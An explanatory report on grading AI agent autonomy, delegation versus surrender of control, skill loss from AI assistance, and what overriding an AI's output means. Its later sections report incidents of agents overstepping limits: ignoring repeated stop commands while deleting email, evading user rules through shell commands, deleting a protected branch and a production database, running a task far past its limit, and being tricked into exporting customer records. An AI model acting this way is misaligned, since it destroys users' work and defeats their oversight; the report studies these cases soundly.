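| 2 | supplies a password and approves or refuses replies when asked | 16 |
| 3 | also answers questions, such as how generous to be with late complaints | 19 |

The agent passes in the third round, so its level is three. It would have been level four with a pass mark of sixteen and level five with a pass mark of twelve. A level assigned this way means little unless the tester also reports the tasks and the pass mark.

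The example also shows that the proposed test mixes design with capability, which Feng and colleagues set out to keep apart. If the maker installs a better model that writes eighteen acceptable replies alone, the agent rises from level three to level five, although nobody has changed the rules on when it consults its user. Design still affects the result, since an agent built to wait for approval would fail the first round.

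They want to use such tests for *autonomy certificates*. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, functions and surroundings. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent stays at or below a certain level. An independent body, such as a government agency or a non-profit organisation, would run private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. Other developers could read the certificate before connecting their own agents to it. A group of only level-one agents would wait for instructions, and a group of level-five agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer it.

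An assisted evaluation is not enough to certify how much freedom an agent will take, because it measures only how little help the agent needs. An agent that needs its user's advice may still go ahead without asking for it. When Zhang and colleagues put agents under pressure, the agents exceeded their instructions in almost a fifth of runs. A certifier would have to test for this separately, with tasks that give the agent an incentive to skip a consultation.

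Certificates can also go out of date. Feng and colleagues would require renewal whenever the agent or its surroundings change, for example when it gains a function that can alter a database. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a case in which only the surroundings change. An agent may have permission to trade alone because it passed tests under certain market conditions. If the market is then severely disrupted, those tests no longer justify the permission. Shajari's system would then restrict the agent, perhaps to smaller trades or to recommendations only. It would also reject queued orders that it had approved before the disruption. Shajari has tried this only with a simulated broker, but the example shows why a renewal rule requires someone to monitor the agent's surroundings as well as its software.

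Some organisations may use the levels without certificates. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) is a scheme for grading agents that organisations build for themselves. It adopts the five roles and calls for stricter governance at the higher levels.

### One product, several grades

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, developed a scale for discussing when an AI teammate should refuse an order, as a guide dog refuses to lead its owner into traffic. The scale runs from zero to five and borrows from the levels for self-driving cars. A factory arm that repeats fixed movements is at level zero. A grammar checker that only suggests corrections is at level one, and a robot vacuum that needs help with new obstacles is at level two. A surgical robot that stitches a wound but hands unexpected bleeding to the surgeon is at level three. Level four is full autonomy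 within limits, as with a warehouse robot inside a fence. Only level five has no human oversight.

At level four, a human can still override Mirsky's robot, while the user of Feng and colleagues' agent mostly waits for its requests. Mirsky says grammar checkers now often correct errors without permission, but still places them at level one. By the definition of assistance and action, a checker that changes the text by itself is acting rather than assisting.

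Morris and colleagues graded autonomy as part of a scheme for describing progress towards artificial general intelligence. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) lists their five levels as tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. These names describe the AI's role, while Feng and colleagues name the user's. "Consultant" is therefore level two on Morris's scale but level three on Feng's, and "collaborator" is level three on Morris's but level two on Feng's. Morris and colleagues expect higher levels of autonomy to become possible as AI improves, whereas Feng and colleagues think a powerful model can be useful at any level.

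The scales can place the same tool at widely different levels. The first release of Google's Gemini Deep Research showed the user a research plan to revise, then searched the web by itself and returned a report. Feng and colleagues put it at level three, because the user can shape the work but does not do it. It fits level two on the scale by Morris and colleagues, since it takes on a substantial task but only when a person asks. It probably belongs at level two on Mirsky's scale as well, because it works alone on a well-defined part of a job. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the plan is at level five, because it waits for approval, and the searches that follow are at level seven or above.

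Translating between scales is no more reliable. The middle level of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five-level scale describes a system that does most tasks alone but relies on a person for critical decisions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, treated that level as equivalent to level two on the scale of user roles. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) used the same middle level in an experiment for a messaging agent that involved its user only when a message might violate privacy. That agent looks much more like level four on the scale of user roles. A buyer who compared two products by number alone could easily choose the more independent one by mistake.

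Most of the scales do agree on one distinction. Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, found no consensus on which levels matter and worked out five of their own with the help of six experts on cars and interfaces. Their version and the four-level scale of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which Lassiter and Bent also describe, both distinguish a system that waits for a yes from one that waits for a no:

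| Scale | Acts only after approval | Acts unless someone objects | Acts regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 5 | 6 | 7 to 10 |
| Choudhuri and colleagues | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Zepf and colleagues, counting from 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| OECD | low | medium | high |
| Feng and colleagues | 1, and 4 for consequential steps | no separate level | 5 |

For the email tool, these columns correspond to settings three, four and five. The scale of user roles differs from the others, but it gives the most detail about what users can do during the work.

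### Grading products or actions

A single level of autonomy often doesn't describe a whole product. Staufer and colleagues, who include Feng, applied the five user roles to the products in their index and found that most covered a range. ChatGPT Agent ranged from level two to level four. HubSpot Breeze, a business product, was at levels one to three while a customer set up an agent, and at level five once that agent ran automatically in response to events. The researchers warn that users of a chat product may not anticipate when a request will trigger consequential actions, because the same window handles simple questions and independent work on the web.

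The autonomy people want also varies between functions of the same product. Zepf and colleagues asked 126 people how much autonomy they wanted for 14 functions of a car, on a scale from zero to four. The average was 2.77 for a weather update and 0.53 for starting a film. A single setting for the whole car would therefore give most people too much or too little autonomy for some functions.

It makes more sense to grade the autonomy of each kind of action. In the public office that Safin and Balta describe, an agent sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible unit. It sends a document by itself when its confidence in the classification is high and otherwise passes it to an expert, so its level of autonomy can change from one document to the next.

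*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a coding agent that decides action by action whether to proceed silently, proceed and mention it in a summary, or stop and ask. It learns from the developer's answers, asking less about parts of a project where the developer repeatedly approves its actions and more about parts where the developer refuses them. In a small test with 11 file changes, a language model judged that a cautious developer would want to be asked about four. Hedwig asked about those four and two others. Claude Code, which was given the same preferences as written rules, asked about only two. For an easy-going developer who needed no questions, Hedwig asked four and Claude Code asked none. The developers were simulated, so the test mainly shows that grading autonomy by action is feasible and can cause some unnecessary interruptions.

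Buyers and regulators still need a short description of a product. An overall grade can provide one if it states the highest level of autonomy the product reaches, as an autonomy certificate would. An average would be less useful, because a tool that requests approval for ninety-nine trivial edits and then deletes a database without approval would have a low average autonomy level.

Even a separate grade for each action leaves out whether anyone can undo it. Safin and Balta point out that this depends on the action and how hard it is to reverse, not on who approved it. A payment is equally hard to recover whether a person approved it carefully or was never asked. Reversibility can also vary between uses of the same function. They grade the public office's emails as reversible because the staff who receive a misdirected document can correct the error, but a mistaken promise of a refund to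 a customer is harder to undo. A scale of autonomy therefore needs a measure of reversibility beside it.

The five user roles have also proved awkward in surveys. Wu and colleagues planned to ask developers which role they took with their coding agents, but people in the pilot found the options hard and slow to interpret. The researchers instead used a scale from one to five, running from close supervision to independent work. However, only three people took part in the think-aloud sessions that prompted such changes, and Feng and colleagues defined the roles for people who design agents, who have more time to study the definitions. The simpler scale also leaves out information, since an answer of "four" does not show whether the developer can still edit the agent's work or take it over.

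An older objection is that levels may not predict how people behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher Kaber, agreed that models based on how people process information may not describe operators in complex systems. They wanted researchers to study the problems that designers of real workplaces face instead of artificial tasks. This objection applies more to predictions about workload or attention than to descriptions of which controls a user has, because a designer can establish that a product has no takeover button without any theory of how people think.

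A description of a tool's controls has to specify who holds them. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) notes that the person who works with an AI system is not always the one who chose its level of autonomy, benefits from it or is responsible for the consequences. Suppose a company runs the email tool at setting five for its sales staff. The manager can change the setting, limit the tool to certain customers or switch it off. The employee whose name appears under the messages can only read the weekly report. A single number for the tool cannot describe both positions, because the employee is an observer while the manager has much more control.

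## What a person gives up by adopting a tool

Levels and roles describe which controls a user has, but not how much losing one matters to a particular person. The freelance translator whose email tool accepted two badly paid jobs and the translator whose injury made typing painful both let the tool answer email on its own, but only the first lost something she wanted to keep. The philosophical concept of personal autonomy helps explain the difference.

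### Governing one's own life

Many accounts of autonomy start from people's attitudes to their own desires. Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* compares drug addicts. One is content to want the drug, while another wishes he did not. When the unwilling addict gives in, he acts on a desire he rejects, and to that extent he fails to govern himself. Gerald Dworkin's 1988 book *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* builds on this idea, defining autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's preferences and to accept them or try to change them in light of deeper values.

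A person can be autonomous and still leave a great deal to others. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who orders his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas, because he wants to hear the Sirens and survive. A person's autonomy depends less on how many emails they write themselves than on whether, if they thought about it, they would endorse letting a tool write them.

Endorsement can itself be suspect. An employee may come to approve of setting five, where the tool answers mail on its own, because his manager chose it and objecting would be risky. According to relational accounts of autonomy, such as those in Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's 2000 collection *Relational Autonomy*, a person's relationships and social position partly determine how far they can govern themselves.

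Carina Prunkl applied the concept to AI in her 2022 article *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*. She distinguishes authenticity, which requires that a person's beliefs and values are really their own, from agency, which requires having real options and being able to act on them. Agency in this sense is a property of people, not tools. An email tool that sends without asking reduces its user's agency. One that gradually persuades its user to sound more aggressive threatens the user's authenticity, even if the user presses Send every time.

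### Delegation and surrender

In their 2019 article *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls proposed that people should keep the power to choose which decisions to make themselves. They may delegate other decisions for good reasons, such as better results, but should be able to take them back. On this view, the freedom to delegate is part of autonomy as long as people can reverse the delegation.

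Handing something over is *delegation* if it is informed, bounded and revocable, and *surrender* if it lacks one of these. The translator with the injury knew what the tool would do, limited it to appointment requests and could switch it off. The email tool can fail each condition separately:

- A user who believes the tool only drafts replies, when it also sends them, has not made an informed choice.
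- A user who tells the tool to "deal with my mail" has set no bounds, so it may accept jobs or end friendships.
- A company that dismissed everyone who understood its refund policy can still switch the tool off, but nobody is left to do its work.

The last case shows why a cancel button alone does not make an arrangement revocable. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), Moon and Boudreaux describe a similar concern about whole societies. According to several theories, people who have given up enough decision-making may no longer have the skills, institutions or political standing to reclaim it.

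A short, well-understood commitment is much closer to delegation than an open-ended one, even if it can't be revoked. Odysseus seems to be a counterexample because he deliberately made his order impossible to revoke, but his ropes came off once the ship had passed the Sirens. Nobody knows everything a tool will do, so the conditions for delegation are also a matter of degree, and many real arrangements fall somewhere between delegation and surrender.

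Neither term describes a salesman whose manager runs the tool in his name, because he gave nothing away himself and someone else made the choice for him.

### What can pass to the tool

People who adopt an email tool usually have the typing in mind. Other things can pass to the tool as well, some of them at low settings:

| What may pass | Example | Lowest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out | The tool sends the promise of a refund. | 4 |
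| Choosing among options | The tool drafts an acceptance when the user could also have refused. | 2 |
| Setting the agenda | The tool treats a complaint as a request for money, so the user never considers offering a repair. | 2 |
| Knowing what happened | The user learns on Friday that the tool declined an invitation on Monday. | 5 |
| Keeping the skill | After a year of suggestions, the user struggles to write a tactful refusal. | 1 |
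| Answering for the result | The customer accepts that the promise was the tool's and not the user's. | none |

A person hands over the carrying out of a task only when the tool acts for them, but even with a tool that never sends anything, they can give up making the choices, setting the agenda and keeping their skill. At setting two, for example, a user can reject an acceptance the tool has drafted, but they first have to notice that there was a choice.

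People can easily overlook that they have given up setting the agenda, because they still make the final decision. *Does the human still make the decision?*, by the blogger benjosaur, discusses this problem in lawmaking. If AI does the earlier work of interpreting events, it shapes the story legislators hear and narrows the responses that seem reasonable to them. The effect depends on whether the earlier steps involve value judgments. Forwarding every report to the same address involves none, but deciding what a complaint is about often does.

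Even people who supervise an agent can lose track of what it did. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. The practitioners understood their agents mainly through what they could see and review, such as changed files and logs. They were less sure how the agents made decisions and used data.

Programmers also report losing some control over their work. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) compares their ratings of 26 activities and experiences with and without AI. Control over the design and architecture of code was among the items that fell most, and respondents reported losing track of what their code was supposed to do more often with AI. Their ratings for finding and fixing bugs barely changed. In another survey, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 93.1% agreed that AI had solved a problem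 for them that they then did not understand. Only 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and programmers may be poor judges of how well they understood their code before they had AI.

The user usually still answers for the result. The customer has a message with the user's name on it and will expect the refund. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, note that when automation moves people from doing a task to supervising it, they remain responsible for the quality of the product and liable for errors. At setting five, a user can lose everything else in the table and still be held responsible for mistakes.

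### An email sent without a preview

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, observed how people react when an agent carries out tasks for them. They screened 64 students at Virginia Tech and selected 20 computer science undergraduates. All 20 had used ChatGPT, but they had little experience with agents. Each received $20 for a session of about 45 minutes with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. The researchers filled the computer with invented documents and gave the agent a test email account.

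Every student did the same five tasks in the same order. After each one, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven measures and described what had been most confusing or risky. The averages for three of the measures were:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
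| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it first. All 20 students mentioned this in their comments, and 18 wrote that they had wanted a preview. Most still judged the text adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction *delegation regret*, in which the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without explicit permission. Eight students had a milder reaction of this kind in the scheduling task, where they were surprised to find that the agent had saved a file on the computer.

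It is debatable whether the email was unauthorised, because the task was to draft *and send* it. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a person to review it. This looks more like delegation that was not fully informed than a clear case of overreach, in which an agent exceeds what its user authorised. The students asked for an email to go out without realising that they would get no chance to read it first.

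Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students withdrew their trust because the email was irreversible and visible to someone else, not simply because the stakes were high. They point out that the assignment check had higher stakes but did not provoke the same reaction. But in that task the agent only identified the right file and left the submission to the student. This difference between assisting and acting could explain the result by itself. The email task also had the lowest rating for success, so disappointment with the text may account for some of the lost trust.

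Twenty people are enough to reveal a large difference when each person rates every task. The wish for approval was significantly higher for the email than for each of the other tasks, even after a correction for multiple comparisons. All 20 students were also concerned about the missing preview. The researchers picked them from computer science students at one university for their varied experience and preferences, so the sample cannot show how common the reaction is among other users. If a random sample of 20 students had been unanimous, it would be likely that more than four in five students shared the concern. The sample also cannot show whether the reaction fades with practice or which feature of the email caused it. The researchers inferred the regret from written comments and did not ask students to rate it.

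Eighteen of the 20 students considered the agent riskier than an ordinary chatbot, but 14 considered it more capable and none said they would never use such a tool. The guardrail they requested most was a better preview before the agent acts.

### The influence of tools that only assist

A preview would not have helped with everything in the table, because tools that leave every action to the user can still affect what the user thinks and says.

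For their 2023 paper *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some participants received suggestions from a language model set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did the attitudes they reported in a survey afterwards. These participants could ignore every suggestion, like a user at setting one of the email tool. The survey came soon after the writing, so it does not show that the change lasted.

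Chatbots can supply whole messages. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They regard a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. In one of their examples, someone who cares about a forest but is short of time asks an AI to write a public comment about a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates the person's position, their beliefs and values are intact but the action is not really theirs.

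Because it is rarely possible to tell from chat logs what a person values, the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A language model rated each relevant conversation on a four-point scale from none to severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgments or actions was rarer. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

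In 0.018% of conversations, a user showed signs of having already acted against their own values. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent AI-written or AI-coached messages to partners, relatives and people they were attracted to. Many regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The chatbot's role counts as assistance because the users had read the messages and sent them themselves. A Send button (setting three) would have given them no more control than they already had.

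These rates are uncertain. Someone who regrets a message may never return to the chatbot to say so, in which case 0.018% is too low. The researchers found that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but that is a lenient standard on a four-point scale. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that judges its tool by user satisfaction could therefore miss this kind of loss or even encourage it.

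### Skills that fade and skills that never form

Relying on a tool can leave experts out of practice and keep beginners from ever learning the skill. The best-known evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before their centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The obvious explanation is that they had begun to rely on the AI, but the patients in the two periods also differed. The researchers adjusted for the differences they knew about, though others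 may remain. They also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

A Norwegian trial looked for the same effect and did not find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

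| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found significantly more polyps while they had AI. After it was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from where they had started, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. For experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a small loss of skill, but not one as large as the Polish study estimated. The trials used different measures and AI systems, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last period. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. It is therefore too early to say that AI makes experienced doctors worse.

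The evidence about beginners is stronger, because researchers have been able to assign access to AI at random. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library that none of them knew. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which could supply the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. The group with AI also finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but the difference could be due to chance.

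Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. According to Anthropic's summary of the trial, the four developers who left all the coding to the AI were the fastest and averaged 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. These groups are tiny. The developers also chose their own approach, so those who asked conceptual questions may have been better learners to begin with.

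*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. The 29 participants with AI scored 89% on a coding assessment, compared with 69% for the 26 without. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the AI group accurately recalled a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of the others. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) warns against judging skill by assisted work. People solving logic puzzles did better with AI than they later did alone. When working alone, those who had asked the AI for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

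*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), however, describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later and was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations. Those who had used the assistant to produce text lost their gains once they no longer had it. The same review reports that in trials with 1,222 participants in total, assistance harmed later unaided performance, mostly among people who requested solutions instead of hints. Beginners seem to lose most when the tool does the part of the work they would have learned from, although the trials did not randomly assign people to explanations or solutions.

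Losing a skill reduces a person's autonomy when they need that skill to see what is going on or to act on their values. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars keeps their autonomy because satellite navigation can still get them where they want to go. Similarly, a developer who forgets the spelling of a command can look it up, but one who never learned to find errors cannot judge the agent's code and may have no practical way to take the work back.

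### How delegation can enlarge autonomy

Handing over decisions can also benefit a person. People have limited time and ability, and those who insisted on making every decision themselves would make many of them badly. By Dworkin's standard, the injured translator became better able to live by her own priorities when she handed over her appointment requests.

Tools can also extend what people can do. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. A doctor looking for dangerous growths finds them more often with the tool, even if using it makes their unaided work slightly worse. This trade-off is less attractive where the system often breaks down, or where the doctor will later work in a hospital without one.

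Deference is not necessarily a loss. Patients follow doctors and clients follow lawyers without giving up control of their lives. Sharma and colleagues do not count deference in itself as disempowering. A person may have good reasons to follow a tool's tax advice, and can save their own judgment for questions that matter more to them.

This case for delegation is persuasive as long as the user gets the benefit. Suppose an email tool saves an employee an hour a day and her manager responds by giving her twice as many customers. She now has less say over her messages and no more time of her own. The argument from time is also stronger for some decisions than for others. Few people value confirming appointments for its own sake, but the other translator valued answering her old friend, and the tool's three polite lines could not be her own letter, however much time they saved.

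Most programmers seem to prefer an AI that works with them to one that automates everything. In the survey behind *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, 87.1% did.

### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about delegation on a much larger scale, to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more intelligent than any human. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to believe that humanity will hand authority to such systems, and in many cases should. Her account of these views relies on unnamed sources.

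Proponents of handing over authority argue that once an AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases demonstrably better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Mills linked this view to remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

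Critics replied that this could gradually lead to the loss of free will. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already criticised what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will displace humans as the driving force in society. Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson (2026), reports that he thought people shared this view because the outcome seemed inevitable to them, not because they thought it good.

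Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he argued that the Axios report had blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a specific task from start to finish. He rejected AI governing society and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, describes his view of AI completing whole tasks as mixed. His examples were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He accepted that society might need to limit how independently AI builds new AI systems, and to slow some uses so that people could adapt to job losses. Axios stood by its report.

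Altman's and Amodei's public positions are closer than the argument suggests. Both called a handover of society a "terrible idea", and both of their companies sell agents that do more and more work alone. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing what they build. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, doubts Amodei's own disavowal, arguing that one can reasonably infer support for a handover from his writing and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit.

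Amodei's distinction is useful whether or not he is sincere, because it largely matches the conditions for delegation. When an AI designs a cancer drug, people have chosen the goal, and regulators and doctors can refuse to use the result. An AI that governed would choose many of the goals itself, and citizens might have to remove it through institutions it controlled. Efficient decisions would not make up for that loss of control. The comparison with self-driving cars is weaker than it looks because a passenger still chooses the destination.

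The distinction is harder to apply when many small tasks add up. Suppose every hospital in a country separately lets an AI decide which patients to treat first. Each hospital has delegated one task and can cancel the contract. Together, they have given AI systems a large influence over who receives care, although no voter or parliament approved it. If the hospitals then stop training staff to make these decisions, they can still cancel the contracts, but they will no longer have people who can make the decisions well.

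## What it means to override an output

Overriding an AI system's output means putting a different decision into effect in its place. For example, if a system moves a hospital patient to the end of a queue, someone can override that ranking by changing the queue. A doctor who objects but cannot change the queue has not overridden the ranking. Cancelling the contract with the AI supplier lets the hospital make future decisions itself, but it does not change that patient's place in the queue.

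### Five powers

People can step in at different moments, so the single word covers five powers:

- refusing an output before it takes effect
- editing an output, or substituting another, before it takes effect
- stopping an action that has already begun
- undoing the effects of a finished action
- withdrawing the tool's standing permission to do things of that kind.

The email tool leaves its user fewer of these powers at the higher settings:

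| Setting | Refuse | Edit | Stop | Undo | Withdraw permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Suggests words | yes | yes | not needed | not needed | yes |
| 2. Leaves a draft | yes | yes | not needed | not needed | yes |
| 3. Waits for Send | yes | if the maker allows it | no | no | yes |
| 4. Sends after a minute | for a minute | for a minute, if the maker allows it | no | no | yes |
| 5. Reports weekly | no | no | no | no | yes |

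A single email sends instantly, so nobody can stop it halfway. Stopping is more useful when the tool is working through two hundred replies and the user notices a mistake in the tenth. The last column is the same for every setting, so a supplier who promises that customers can always switch the tool off has not said whether they can change a particular reply.

Stopping an action often leaves a job half done. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interruption, in which the user halts the agent, from takeover, in which the user also assumes control of the task. Designers have to decide whether an interrupted agent should abort at once or finish its current step, and how the user can safely reverse what it has done. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs a case from public complaints about coding agents in which a user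 typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing but then, without being told to, ran a command to reverse its changes. It did not check whether this would destroy unsaved work.

Withdrawing permission differs from the other powers because it affects only future outputs. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, makes a similar distinction between a temporary intervention and a lasting reconfiguration. On an office coffee machine, turning a knob to add water to one cup is an intervention, and the next person's coffee comes out as usual. Changing the preset amount is a reconfiguration. If almost everyone turns the knob, the preset is probably wrong. Likewise, a user who rewrites every refund reply should change the tool's instructions.

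### Monitoring, appeals, off-switches and obedience

Monitoring lets a person see what a tool is doing but not change it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 publicly documented incidents involving chatbots and agents. In one, someone used a request that looked like routine administration to trick a financial firm's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records. The system logged the export only after the data had left. An override still depends on some monitoring, because nobody can replace an output they have not noticed.

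A person who appeals an output asks someone else to decide again. The appeal succeeds only if someone who can override the output does so and the correction lasts. Microsoft Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. The result disappeared for three days and then returned. The journalist could complain, but he could not correct the system himself.

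An off-switch stops everything a tool does. Herrmann describes truck drivers who switch off their automatic brake assistant near motorway entrances, where merging cars can trigger unwanted braking, and then sometimes forget to switch it on again. A button that suspended the assistant briefly would let drivers overrule one braking decision without losing the protection for the rest of the journey. Herrmann also notes that people tend to avoid an emergency stop when restarting is slow or expensive, so they may put up with a bad output if stopping the tool is the only remedy.

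A system's disposition to accept correction is also distinct from a person's ability to override it. An agent may usually obey a typed "stop", but the model still has to interpret it like any other instruction. A safety researcher at Meta used her phone to tell an agent repeatedly to stop deleting her email, but it continued. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, more than 200 messages had been permanently deleted. Ending the program worked because it didn't require the agent's cooperation. Conversely, even a perfectly obedient agent is of little use to someone who has no way to reach it.

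*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes alignment, which shapes how an agent responds to reasons, from containment, which limits what the agent can do whatever its disposition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) lists auditability, interruptibility and human oversight separately among its ten principles for managing agents.

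### When an override is effective

A *nominal override* exists in the design or the rules, whether or not anyone could use it well. An *effective override* requires that the person know there is something to override, understand it well enough to choose something better, and have enough time, the authority to decide and the means to act. The system also has to comply.

In 16 of Yan's 30 cases, people noticed the problem only once there was damage. Nine people noticed during the action, five noticed afterwards but before it had further effects, and no report described anyone noticing before the action began. These figures can't be used to estimate how often users of coding agents miss problems, because Yan selected well-documented failures and someone who catches a bad command in time has less reason to file a complaint.

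To override an output, a person needs to understand the control as well as the output. In 17 of the cases, the control worked as built, but users could not see what it covered. One Claude Code user had written safety rules for part of a project. The rules loaded only when the agent opened files with a particular function, but the agent edited the files with shell commands instead. It corrupted a file, and the damaged version reached the backups before the user noticed. Yan classified only three cases as failures of a control that the user had understood correctly. In one, Google's Gemini CLI listed 14 active rules against dangerous commands and then twice deleted a branch (a separate line of work in a project) that the rules should have protected. Yan coded all the cases alone, so another researcher might draw the line between hidden limits and broken controls differently.

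Some actions finish before anyone can stop them. A coding agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS and its backups in about nine seconds. Wang and colleagues found 60 incidents in which people could see a failure but had no real chance to prevent its effects, and 54 of these involved agents working with high autonomy. They caution that such counts don't measure how common the failures are, because they include only what the press and incident databases recorded.

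A person can also have the authority to override an output but not the means, or the reverse. A German man had the right to silence the Alexa speaker that was playing loud music in his empty flat at two in the morning, but he could not do it from his phone. His neighbours called the police, who went in and unplugged it. An employee whose manager runs the email tool may have a working Stop button but be under orders not to use it.

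Even a well-informed person with the right controls depends on the system to comply. One of Yan's complainants limited a scheduled task to 17 runs but counted 116 in the logs. Across the 30 cases, people's attempts to intervene fully contained the problem in six, partly contained it in eight and failed in eight. In the other eight, nobody tried to intervene or the outcome is unknown.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask when a person who oversees an AI system can reduce its risks. They name four conditions:

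| Sterz and colleagues' condition | What it requires | Closest condition for an effective override |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can make a relevant difference. | authority, means and a system that complies |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation and the possible remedies. | knowing about the output and understanding it |
| Self-control | The person can choose a course of action and carry it out. | none |
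| Fitting intentions | The person wants to do the job properly. | none |

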